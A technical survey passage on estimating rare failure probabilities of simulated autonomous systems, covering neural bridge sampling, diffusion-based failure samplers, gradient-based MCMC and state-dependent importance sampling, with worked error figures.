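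A tester can look for missed failures by repeating the procedure with different scores and more samples. Plain Monte Carlo can check the results at a lower threshold, such as a drift of one metre instead of 1.5, where failures are common enough to count directly. Newer methods also try to cover several groups of failures. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several sampling distributions that push one another apart, so that they cover different failure regions, and then uses importance sampling. The method does not require the number of regions in advance, and it reserves some samples for exploration. Even so, it may miss a small region if the scores of nearby samples do not indicate it.

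## Rare failures of simulated closed-loop systems found by neural bridge sampling

Multilevel splitting, which uses random moves, could take 27 million runs to estimate a failure probability of one in a million. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, estimated probabilities nearly as small from about 100,000 runs, though not always accurately. Their method guides its moves with gradients and replaces the hard thresholds of splitting with gradual ones.

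### A run as a function of its random parameters

As before, $x$ contains every random number that the simulator uses in a run, and a safety score $r(x)$ measures how well the run went. The run fails if the score is at or below a threshold $c$, so the failure probability is

$$\mu = P\big(r(X) \le c\big).$$

The method also uses the distance to failure, $V(x) = \max\{0,\, r(x) - c\}$, which is zero for every failed run.

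### A ladder of distributions

The method moves from ordinary runs to failures through a ladder of distributions $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_K$. The density of $P_k$ is proportional to

$$\rho_k(x) = p(x)\,e^{-\beta_k V(x)}, \qquad 0 = \beta_0 < \beta_1 < \dots < \beta_K.$$

Failed runs keep their full weight at every level, while safe runs lose weight according to their distance from failure. Tit and colleagues used the same kind of distribution in 2023 for single inputs.

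The normalising constant $Z_k = \int \rho_k(x)\,dx$ is the total weight left at level $k$, with $Z_0 = 1$. Failed runs make up a share $\mu/Z_K$ of the last distribution, so

$$\mu = P_K\big(V(X)=0\big)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}.$$

The program chooses the levels as it goes. From $N$ samples $x_i$ of $P_k$, it calculates the share of the weight that would remain at a higher value $\beta$:

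$$b(\beta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-(\beta-\beta_k)V(x_i)}.$$

The next $\beta$ is the largest that keeps this share at 0.3 or more, so each level makes failures up to 3.3 times as common. The method stops adding levels when failures make up a chosen share of the samples, and a second condition keeps the last level from overshooting that share. Estimating a failure probability of 3.6 in a million took 11 levels.

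At each new level, the program copies and moves the samples as in splitting, but picks which samples to copy with probabilities proportional to their new weights.

### Moving samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats each sample like a ball on a surface whose height is $-\log \rho_k(x)$. The ball gets a random momentum $v$ and rolls for a short time, and its new position is the proposal. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution under $p$, the total energy is, up to a constant,

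$$H(x,v) = \tfrac12|x|^2 + \beta_k V(x) + \tfrac12|v|^2.$$

One move with step size $\varepsilon$ has five parts:

1. Draw $v$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Replace $v$ with $v - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\beta_k \nabla V(x)$.
3. Set $x' = x\cos\varepsilon + v\sin\varepsilon$ and $v' = v\cos\varepsilon - x\sin\varepsilon$.
4. Replace $v'$ with $v' - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\beta_k \nabla V(x')$.
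5. Accept $x'$ with probability $\min\{1, e^{H(x,v)-H(x',v')}\}$ and otherwise keep $x$.

The gradient $\nabla V$ points towards safer runs, so parts 2 and 4 push the sample towards failure. Part 3 is the exact motion of a ball in the bowl $\tfrac12|x|^2$, which keeps the disturbances realistic. Without the pushes, the move would be the gradient-free proposal from the previous section with $\sigma = \tan\varepsilon$. A failed run has $V = 0$ and gets no push, so samples in the failure region follow the ordinary probabilities.

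The five-part move preserves volume, so the acceptance rule needs no correction for samples being crowded together. Simply shifting every sample towards failure would not work, because it would crowd the samples in some places, and correcting for that would require second derivatives of the score.

### Bridge sampling

The share $b(\beta)$ is already an estimate of $Z_{k+1}/Z_k$, but a crude one, because the program chose $\beta$ to make it 0.3. Bridge sampling gives a better estimate by using the samples from both levels:

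$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P_{k-1}}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k(X)/\rho_{k-1}(X)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(X)/\rho_k(X)}\big]}.$$

The numerator equals $\int\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\rho_k}\,dx$ divided by $Z_{k-1}$. The denominator is the same integral divided by $Z_k$, so the integral cancels.

Suppose that 10% of the runs at one level are failures, and that the next level reduces the weight of every other run to a ninth. The total weight falls to $0.1 + 0.9/9 = 0.2$ of its old value, so half of the runs at the next level are failures. The numerator of the bridge estimate is $0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4$ and the denominator is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, which gives the correct ratio of 0.2. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, the relative standard error is about 2.2%, compared with 4.2% for an estimate that uses only the old samples.

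The error depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ are their normalised densities, the overlap is $G = \int \sqrt{p_{k-1}\,p_k}\,dx$, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. For large $N$, the relative variance of the estimated ratio is

$$\frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{G^2} - 1\right).$$

### A learned change of variables

Adding levels would increase the overlap between neighbours but require more simulations. Sinha and colleagues instead changed the variables. Suppose that one level is a standard normal distribution around 0 and the next has the same shape around 3. Their overlap is only 0.32, which gives a relative variance of $17/N$. Subtracting 3 from every sample of the second level makes the two distributions identical and removes this error.

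Real failure regions have more complicated shapes, so the method trains a normalizing flow at each level. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function, here a function $W_k$ that turns the level's samples into approximately standard normal ones. In the new variables $y = W_k(x)$, the unnormalised density is

$$\phi_k(y) = \rho_k\big(W_k^{-1}(y)\big)\,\big|\det J_k(y)\big|,$$

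where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $W_k^{-1}$. The determinant accounts for stretching, so the total weight is still $Z_k$, and the bridge formula works with $\phi$ in place of $\rho$. This step is called warping. The program also makes its Hamiltonian moves in the warped variables, where the distribution is closer to a round cloud and easier to explore.

Training the flow takes no extra simulations, but the bridge estimate does, because mapping a sample from one level through one flow and back through the other produces a different run that has to be simulated. With $N$ samples, $K$ levels and $T$ moves per sample at each level, the total is $N(1+KT) + 2KN$ simulations. Sinha and colleagues used 1,000 samples and eight moves, so 11 levels took 111,000 simulations.

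### The experiments of 2020

The first test was a function of two standard normal variables, $r(x) = -\min(|x_1|, x_2)$ with $c = -3$. A failure requires both $x_2 \ge 3$ and $|x_1| \ge 3$, so there are two separate failure regions. Simply shifting samples along the gradient would collapse them onto the lines $x_2 = |x_1|$.

The second test was a simulated car in a valley, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Other researchers had proved that the car earns a reward above 90 if it starts at rest from any position in a certain range. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover. The speed had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the simulator's units, and the reward fell to 90 or less in 16 of every million runs.

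The third test compared two designs for a rocket that lands vertically in gusty wind, one with boosters that could add 15% to the main engine's thrust and one with boosters that could add 10%. A run failed if the rocket landed more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. A conventional feedback rule, not a neural network, controlled the rocket.

The last test was a racing game in which a network steers using an image of the track. Two networks were tested. AttentionAgentRacer selects a few patches of the image, while WorldModelRacer compresses the image and has a memory. The random parameters are the angles and distances of 12 checkpoints, from which the game builds the track. Both networks had an average reward of about 900, and a run counted as a failure if its reward was 150 or less.

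Each method used roughly the same number of simulations. The errors in the table are root-mean-square relative errors over ten repetitions, calculated from the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues published.

| System | Random parameters | Reference failure probability | Simulations per estimate | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge without warping | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
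| Test function | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 111,000 | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car in a valley | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 101,000 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket, 15% boosters | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket, 10% boosters | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 71,000 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 101,000 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

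Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test, but ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of the error. For plain Monte Carlo, the exact error is $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$. This is 79% for the car in the valley, so the 49% in the table was low by chance. Sinha and colleagues were therefore probably wrong to conclude that splitting and the unwarped bridge did worse than plain Monte Carlo on this car.

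By the same formula, plain simulation would need about 54 million runs to match neural bridge sampling on the test function, 490 times as many as neural bridge sampling used. It would need 47 times as many for the first rocket, about seven times as many for the car in the valley and the second rocket, and only about twice as many for AttentionAgentRacer. These ratios could easily be off by a factor of two. Splitting might have done better with other settings, because it made only ten moves per copied sample, whereas Webb and colleagues had used at least 100.

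The reference values for the car and the rockets came from 50 million plain runs each, so they are accurate to within about 4%. The racing game took up to a minute per run, so its reference values came from 2 million runs, with only about 50 failures for one network and about 19 for the other, WorldModelRacer. For these two networks, the errors in the table measure only how much the ten estimates varied. The difference between 50 and 19 failures is still too large to be chance, so WorldModelRacer was less likely to fail badly, although its average reward was slightly lower.

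The samples also showed how the systems failed. Gusts at high and medium altitude caused most of the rockets' failures. The racing networks failed on tracks where the angle or distance changed sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

### What the efficiency proof assumes

If $D$ is an upper limit on $1/G^2$ for all neighbouring levels, the squared relative error of the estimate is at most about $2KD/N$. The number of levels $K$ and the number of simulations per sample both grow with the logarithm of $1/\mu$. For a given accuracy, the total number of simulations therefore grows as $(\log \mu)^2$, compared with $1/\mu$ for plain Monte Carlo.

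The proof assumes a large $N$ and enough moves at each level to make the samples independent of each other and of the previous level. With warping, it also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee.

Without warping, the limit $D$ follows from how the program chooses its levels. Every safe run keeps a fraction of its weight, between 0 and 1, from one level to the next, and the average fraction is at least 0.3. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number, so $G^2 \ge 0.3$ and $D \le 1/0.3$. With ten levels and 1,000 samples, the relative error should then be at most $\sqrt{2 \times 10/(0.3 \times 1000)}$, or 26%.

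The unwarped bridge's error stayed within its limit on the test function and both rockets. It was far above the limit for the car in the valley (62%) and the racing networks (about 90%), so the samples there were probably not close to independent. A tester can estimate the method's error from a single run, because the samples also give an estimate of $G$. But that calculation also assumes independent samples, so it would underestimate the error in these cases.

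Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, train a flow to generate independent samples for each level of a similar ladder, instead of using MCMC. They then use the last flow for importance sampling. In ten test cases, their method was more accurate than six others and used fewer simulations. But if the flow misses a failure region, the estimate will usually be too low.

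### Correlated disturbances as functions of independent noise

In the rocket test, the wind in each second was independent of the wind before. It consisted of three normal random numbers and two coin flips per second, which makes 100 random parameters in 20 seconds. Real gusts last longer, but a tester can add this without changing the sampling method. Let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be independent standard normal numbers, and calculate the wind from them inside the simulator:

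$$w_1 = z_1, \qquad w_t = 0.7\,w_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-0.7^2}\;z_t.$$

Each $w_t$ still has a standard normal distribution, but successive values now have a correlation of 0.7. The program still samples $z$ from the same distribution, and only the function $r(z)$ has changed.

Correlation between successive gusts can greatly increase the failure probability. Suppose a rocket without feedback misses its pad if the sum of 20 gusts exceeds 20. If the gusts are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 4.5, and the failure probability is about four in a million. If successive gusts have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation is 9.9, and the failure probability is about 2%. The difference should be smaller for a real rocket, because feedback would correct part of a steady push.

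The same approach works for any model that gives the distribution of the next disturbance from the earlier ones. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the next disturbance given the earlier ones, and $\Phi$ is that of the standard normal distribution, the next disturbance is

$$x_t = F^{-1}\big(\Phi(z_t) \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\big).$$

For the detector with bursts of misses, this means a miss whenever $\Phi(z_t)$ is below 0.7 after a miss or below 1/30 after a detection. A condition that lasts for the whole run, such as fog, needs only one extra number at the start. The tester still has to get the correlation right.

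### Scores that jump and simulators without gradients

Missed detections and coin flips are hard to handle with gradients. A small change in $z_t$ usually has no effect, but at one point it turns a detection into a miss and the score jumps. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The same is true for the rocket's 40 coin flips, so the gradient could guide at most 60 of its 100 random parameters.

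In the extreme case, the score records only whether a run crashed. Then $V$ is the same for all safe runs, so its gradient is zero and the method has to search for crashes at random. A score such as the smallest distance to another car is much better.

Even with a continuous score, $V$ has a corner where runs begin to fail. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Neural Bridge Sampling* (2020) objected that this corner violates the smoothness and reversibility conditions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and added, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." The meta-review asked for evidence that the method was valid, so the published paper states the assumption that samples land exactly on a corner with probability zero. This assumption is probably enough, because the pushes depend only on the sample's position and each move can still be reversed. The corner makes the program reject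 more proposals, but it should not bias the estimate.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a smooth weight, $e^{-\Delta^2/(2\epsilon)}$, where $\Delta$ is the distance to failure and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A larger $\epsilon$ makes it easier for the sampler to move between failure regions, but the sample then includes more safe runs.

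The racing game could not supply gradients because its simulation includes a program that draws the image. Sinha and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that predicts the reward from the 24 track parameters, and used that model's gradient. They refitted the model to the latest 1,000 runs at each level. A poor fit makes the moves less effective, but the acceptance rule can still use the true reward from the simulator.

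In other simulated robotics and control problems, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) found that MCMC converged more than twice as fast with gradients as without them. Gradients take extra computation, but Sinha and colleagues counted a simulation with its gradient as one simulation. This favours their method over splitting if gradients are slow to compute.

### Separate failure regions and long runs

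Gradients lead each sample to a nearby failure region, but they don't help the sample cross from one region to another. The method starts with samples spread over all ordinary runs, so several regions can receive samples early on, but a region may still lose all its samples by chance at later levels. AttentionAgentRacer had two distinct groups of failing tracks and WorldModelRacer had one, which may partly explain why the estimates for AttentionAgentRacer varied more.

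Delecki and colleagues start many separate MCMC chains from different disturbances (10 or 20 in two of their tests), which finds more failure regions. But if each chain stays in the region where it started, the share of samples in a region depends on the starting points rather than on how likely that type of failure is.

Long runs with fresh noise at every step are even harder. With six random numbers per step, a run of 1,000 steps has 6,000 of them, and a flow trained on 1,000 samples is unlikely to learn such a distribution. Sinha and colleagues had to use a smaller flow even for the rocket's 100 parameters. Gradients can also become extreme in a closed loop. If a disturbance's effect on the state grows by 5% at each step, it is about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps, and the program must then make tiny moves to avoid constant rejections.

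None of the 2020 experiments tested a neural network controller with new noise at each step. In the valley and race-track experiments, all the randomness came before the first step, and the rocket experiment had noise throughout but no neural network. Delecki and colleagues came closer by testing a network that balances a pendulum while it receives a random push every tenth of a second for five seconds. They criticised earlier MCMC methods, including neural bridge sampling, as suitable only for low-dimensional problems, although the rocket experiment had 100 random parameters and their pendulum had 50. In all their tests, their gradient-based method found failures more efficiently than black-box methods, and in more parts of the disturbance space. It produces examples of failures but does not estimate the failure probability.

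## Sampling the failures of a car at an intersection

The gradient-based method of 2023 produced failing runs, but a tester cannot tell from these alone whether they are typical. To judge that, the tester needs a large set of failures from ordinary, independent runs. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, 2025) obtained such a set by simulating a car at a four-way intersection about 800 million times in three weeks.

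The tested car comes from the south. A second car, the intruder, comes from one of the four roads, which makes four scenarios. Both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The tested controller is therefore not a neural network. At each of 23 steps, the tested car measures the intruder's relative position and velocity with random errors. A run fails if the cars collide.

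### One total for four scenarios

The study reports 1,028, 1,892, 1,083 and 1,017 failures for the south, north, west and east scenarios, but only one figure for the number of runs. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the number for each scenario:

| Intruder comes from | Independent runs | Failures | Failure probability |
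|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ |

The runs add up to 771 million, so the figure of 800 million covers all four scenarios. Dividing the 1,892 failures in the north scenario by 800 million would give a failure probability 320 times too low. The pooled rate of 5,020 failures in 771 million runs, or 6.5 in a million, is also misleading, because 92% of the runs were in the south scenario, where failures are rarest. If the intruder came from each road equally often, the failure probability would be the plain average of the four rates, about 220 in a million.

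Each rate has a relative standard error of about 3% or less. But the rates do not describe a real car, because the researchers chose the noise level to produce a reasonable number of collisions. They also drew the errors independently at each step, whereas a real sensor may misjudge a distance in the same direction for several seconds.

### The failure distribution

The failure distribution, $p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}/\mu$, is the ordinary distribution of runs restricted to failures and rescaled, so failing runs keep their relative probabilities. If all four roads at the intersection are equally common, 87% of failures would be in the north scenario, 11% in the east, 2.5% in the west and 0.2% in the south.

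Wang and colleagues first tried to train one sampler for all four scenarios. Failures from the north soon dominated its training data, and it missed the other kinds. Northern failures do make up a large majority of the failure distribution, but a sampler should also produce the rare kinds occasionally. The researchers therefore trained a separate sampler for each scenario.

Each sampler takes the starting state $s_1$ as given and draws a sequence $e$ of sensor errors from

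$$p(e \mid \text{failure}, s_1) \propto P(\text{failure} \mid s_1, e)\,p(e).$$

The first factor can lie between 0 and 1, because the intruder's behaviour and the car's destination also vary. A tester who wants failing runs in their true proportions must therefore also draw starting states as often as they occur among failing runs. Suppose half of all starting states lead to a collision once in 1,000 runs and the other half once in 100,000. The first group then accounts for 99% of all collisions, but a sampler given starting states at their ordinary frequencies would take only half of its failures from that group, even if it sampled perfectly from each state.

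### Learning which sensor errors cause collisions

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic samples. During training, a program takes an example, here a sequence of 92 sensor errors, and mixes in a little random noise $z_k$ at each of 1,000 steps:

$$e_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\;e_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\;z_k.$$

By the last step, almost nothing of the example is left. The network learns to undo one step at a time, so it can later start from pure noise and produce a new sequence in 1,000 steps. It also receives the starting state and a desired value for the smallest distance between the cars, which is set to zero to request a collision.

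Collisions are too rare to provide the training data directly, so the training approaches them in stages:

1. Simulate 256 runs with ordinary sensor errors, train the model on them, and set a threshold at the distance below which the closest 10% of runs fall.
2. Ask the model for 256 new error sequences with desired distances between zero and the threshold, and simulate them.
3. Reset the threshold from the new runs in the same way, and train the model on all runs so far that fall below it.
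4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero or stops changing.

Multilevel splitting uses similar thresholds, but it has an acceptance rule that keeps the samples in the right proportions. The diffusion model has no such rule and learns partly from its own output, so if it starts to generate one type of failure too often, later stages may not correct this.

Wang and colleagues therefore compared the failures it generated with the independent ones, using two measures, density and coverage. They drew a ball around each independent failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other independent failures. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of balls that a generated failure falls into, divided by five. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*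 (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) had used the same measures for an earlier sampler with a fixed starting state.

With equally many failures of both kinds, a perfect sampler would have a density of about 1 and a coverage of about 97%. It would miss a ball only if the five failures nearest to the centre were all independent ones, which happens one time in 32.

| Scenario | Generated runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
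|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.3% | 0.90 | 80% |
| North | 0.5% | 0.96 | 90% |
| West | 0.9% | 0.87 | 43% |
| East | 1.6% | 0.89 | 78% |

In the south scenario, collisions were almost 150,000 times as common among generated runs as among ordinary ones, but in the north they were only about six times as common. Training for the north also took 90 hours, so the sampler saves little effort where failures are already fairly common. Density measures only whether the generated failures are realistic, so it is good in the west even though the sampler missed more than half of the balls.

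The cross-entropy method, which fits a normal distribution to the most dangerous runs at each stage, did worse. It found no failures in the south, and its coverage was between 24% and 48% in the other scenarios. In the north, 1.3% of its runs failed, more than with the diffusion model, but its coverage was only about half as high, which can happen when a sampler repeats one kind of failure.

None of these percentages is a failure probability. To calculate one by importance sampling, a tester would need to know how likely the diffusion model was to generate each sequence. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which connects diffusion models to importance sampling, points out that such likelihoods are rarely available explicitly in realistic tests.

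### Planning with predicted failures

A car could use such a sampler while driving, but the diffusion model takes 25 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to do the same in a single step, which takes 0.28 seconds. Coverage fell in every scenario, from 80% to 74% in the south and from 90% to 20% in the north, though they call the quality comparable.

Their planner repeats four steps as the car approaches the intersection:

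1. Measure the intruder's position and velocity, and generate 200 error sequences for this situation.
2. Simulate both cars under the IDM with these errors, and keep the 40 runs in which they come closest.
3. Choose the accelerations that maximise the smallest distance between the car and any position the intruder takes in these 40 runs.
4. Carry out the first acceleration.

In tests from the start of a run, only 1–2% of the fast model's sequences led to a collision in the north, west and east scenarios, so most of the 40 runs are probably near misses. Close to the intersection, where the samplers were not trained, the planner keeps the last 40 runs and discards those that no longer fit the intruder's measured position. It then takes the most cautious acceleration that the IDM would choose for any of the remaining runs.

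In 130,000 independent runs, the planner had 11 collisions. The IDM had 29, close to the 28 expected if all four roads were equally common. The difference between the two controllers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Both controllers were also too slow to reach their destination within 23 steps in about 86% of runs.

The samplers could not have supplied this comparison, because they describe only the failures of a car that follows the IDM.

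### Gradients through a whole run

The 2023 method by Delecki and colleagues, which uses no diffusion model, treats the search for failures as Bayesian inference. It infers which disturbances are likely to have occurred, given that the run failed. It samples all the disturbances of a run together and replaces the exact failure condition with the smooth weight $e^{-\Delta^2/(2\epsilon)}$ from the previous section, where $\Delta$ is the distance to failure. Suppose a pendulum fails when it leans by 0.5 radians, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A run that reaches 0.4 radians then has a weight of 0.61, compared with 1 for a failure, and one that stays upright has a weight of about four in a million.

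Software calculates the gradient through the entire simulation, including the controller, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this gradient to move from one run to the next. Each sample is a complete run, so the loop does not have to be a Markov chain in the physical state, and the method can test controllers with memory.

The researchers compared the method with plain simulation and with particle Gibbs, a form of MCMC that needs no gradients:

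| System | Controller | Failing share with gradients | Particle Gibbs | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum under random pushes | Neural network | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | IDM | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | Neural network | 16% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

Ten thousand pendulum runs took 22 minutes with gradients and 2 minutes without. The runs with gradients still produced about 450 failures per minute, compared with 15 for those without, although the MCMC draws are not independent. Some of the remaining draws are safe because of the smoothing, and a tester can discard them without changing the proportions among the failures.

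In the most likely failures of the lander, the altimeter first read slightly too low and then too high at a critical moment, so the lander did not increase its thrust in time. In some of the failures involving a pedestrian, the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. A safety requirement that counts every contact as a failure doesn't distinguish these runs from ones where the car is to blame.

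### Disturbances that depend on the present state

The importance sampling method that Delecki and colleagues published in December 2024 does estimate a failure probability. It uses a new distribution of disturbances at every step, because one fixed distribution works poorly over a long run. For example, a push to the left topples a pendulum that leans left but steadies one that leans right.

A fixed distribution also changes the disturbances at steps where they hardly matter, and every change makes the weights more uneven. If the disturbances are standard normal and the tester shifts their mean by $\delta$ at $T$ steps, the average squared weight is $e^{T\delta^2}$, compared with 1 if all weights were equal. For $\delta = 0.3$, it is about 66 million if the tester shifts the mean at 200 steps, but about 6 if the tester shifts it only at the 20 steps that matter.

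The new method draws each disturbance from a normal distribution $q_\theta(x \mid s)$ that depends on the current state $s$. One neural network sets the mean and a second sets the spread. The networks only have to learn the distribution of the next disturbance in each state, instead of a joint distribution over all the disturbances in a run.

The ideal training examples would come from the failure distribution, which is not available. A technique called Markov score ascent approximates them with MCMC while the training is under way. The program keeps a set of runs and repeats three steps:

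1. For each run $\tau$ in the set, simulate a new run $\tau'$ with the current networks.
2. Replace $\tau$ with $\tau'$ with probability $\min\{1, \tilde w(\tau')/\tilde w(\tau)\}$, where
$$\tilde w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{q_\theta(\tau)} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\tau)-\gamma)/\beta}}.$$
3. Adjust the networks to make the disturbances in the updated set more likely, by increasing the sum of $\log q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ over all runs and steps.

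The second factor in $\tilde w$ is another smooth version of the failure condition. It is close to 1 for clear failures, 1/2 at the threshold and close to 0 for safe runs. If the exact condition were used instead, nearly all new runs would have weight zero early in training.

The MCMC draws are used only to train the networks. The estimate of the failure probability uses every newly simulated run, whether or not it enters the set, weighting each by $p/q_\theta$ and applying the exact failure condition. Dependence between the MCMC draws therefore doesn't bias the estimate, though poor training would make it less precise.

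The researchers made ten estimates for each of four systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average relative errors. The fourth method, PG-AIS, learns its sampling distribution by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

| System | Random numbers per run | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | PG-AIS | State-dependent method |
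|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

For the F-16, plain simulation would need roughly 1.2 million runs, 24 times as many, to be as accurate. The reference probabilities are also estimates, from 10 million independent runs per system. For the pendulum, those runs contained only about 200 failures, so its reference value has a standard error of about 7%. An average error of 6% is therefore as small as this comparison can measure.

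The cross-entropy method pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value, but they varied by only about five percentage points, so a tester who only repeated the procedure would have had no reason to doubt them.

The pendulum had a rule-based controller, and the car used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The aircraft test left out the image-based detector and assumed perfect detection of the other aircraft. The method only requires running the system, but these results don't show how accurate it is when the system includes a neural network.

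### Reinforcement learning to find a starting point

An MCMC chain for failures has to begin with a failing run, and finding one by chance may take billions of attempts. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), find one by adaptive stress testing. To search for the most likely failing run, this form of reinforcement learning rewards a program for choosing likely disturbances and for getting closer to failure.

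The chain then makes small random changes to all the disturbances and accepts or rejects each new run by the Metropolis rule. The resulting samples are examples of failures and do not give the probability of failure.

To estimate the probability, the researchers use path sampling. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest distance to failure in a run, and let $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ be the average over a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{-\eta d(x)}$. As $\eta$ grows, the total weight falls from 1 to $\mu$. A small increase in $\eta$ lowers the logarithm of the total weight by that increase times the average distance, so

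$$\ln \mu = -\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_\eta[d(X)]\,d\eta.$$

The program estimates the integral by running a separate MCMC chain for each of many random points along the path.

In the first test, an aircraft that has lost control of its altitude drifts up or down at random in each of five steps, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per step, and fails if it ends more than 15 metres too low. The exact probability of failure is known to be $9.85 \times 10^{-12}$, so plain simulation would need about 100 billion runs to produce a single failure. After 100,000 learning episodes, the researchers ran 10,000 chains of 1,000 draws each and estimated $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, with a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

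When the researchers repeated the estimate with 1,000 random seeds, the results were too high by an average of 0.7 standard errors on the logarithmic scale. Given the published estimate's standard error, that is a factor of about 1.5. The cause is unproven, but one possibility is that every chain starts from a failed run, where the distance is zero, even at points on the path where most runs should be safe. The early draws would then make the average distance too small.

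The most likely failing run also differs from a typical one. In this example, it drops 3 metres at every step, whereas the drops in a typical failing run vary by about 0.9 metres. Even a chain that starts from the most likely failing run therefore needs time to spread out.

The second test used a hovering drone whose control program had a sign error that switched off the position correction along the two diagonals. Ten million plain runs produced no failures. After about 10,000 learning runs, the chain produced many failures along the diagonals, but the samples still had some of the starting points' asymmetry. The researchers did not estimate a failure probability for the drone, and neither test involved a neural network controller.

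### Checking examples and probabilities

A tester can easily confirm that a run from any of these methods fails by simulating it again with the same random numbers. To confirm that failures appear in the right proportions, the tester needs a set of independent failures, and collecting 1,000 takes about $1000/\mu$ runs. For a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in two million runs, Delecki and colleagues needed two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

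Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of runs, compared with 67% for the diffusion model, but its coverage was 3%, compared with 88%. Even a reference set of 1,000 independent failures has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up one in 1,000 failures.

Reference values can also be wrong. For a simple test function, the same study gives a failure probability of $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, about ten times the exact value of $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

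Independent runs of a well-developed commercial system may produce no failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a driverless truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. Two thousand independent runs produced no collisions. The diffusion method produced nine collisions in 300 runs, and the truck's brakes could not have prevented four of them. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its 300 runs, but the collisions tended to follow a single pattern.

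These collisions are useful to engineers, but nobody knows how representative they are. The 2,000 safe runs imply a failure probability below 0.15%, with 95% confidence. Collecting a reference set of 1,000 failures would therefore probably take at least 670,000 runs, or about a year at the speed of the original test.

Warner and colleagues use a noise model with the largest sensor errors a specification would allow, and expect a sensor that meets the specification to be at least as safe. The sensor may be less safe if its real errors persist for several seconds, because the specification limits only the typical size of an error at each step.

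An estimated probability can be wrong even if every failure behind it is real. With importance sampling, the tester should check whether a few runs carry most of the total weight. With path sampling, chains that start from different types of failure should give the same average distances. Plain runs provide a further check, but only against estimates that are too high. The 2,000 safe truck runs would cast doubt on an estimate of 1%, but they could not show that an estimate of one in a million is too low.
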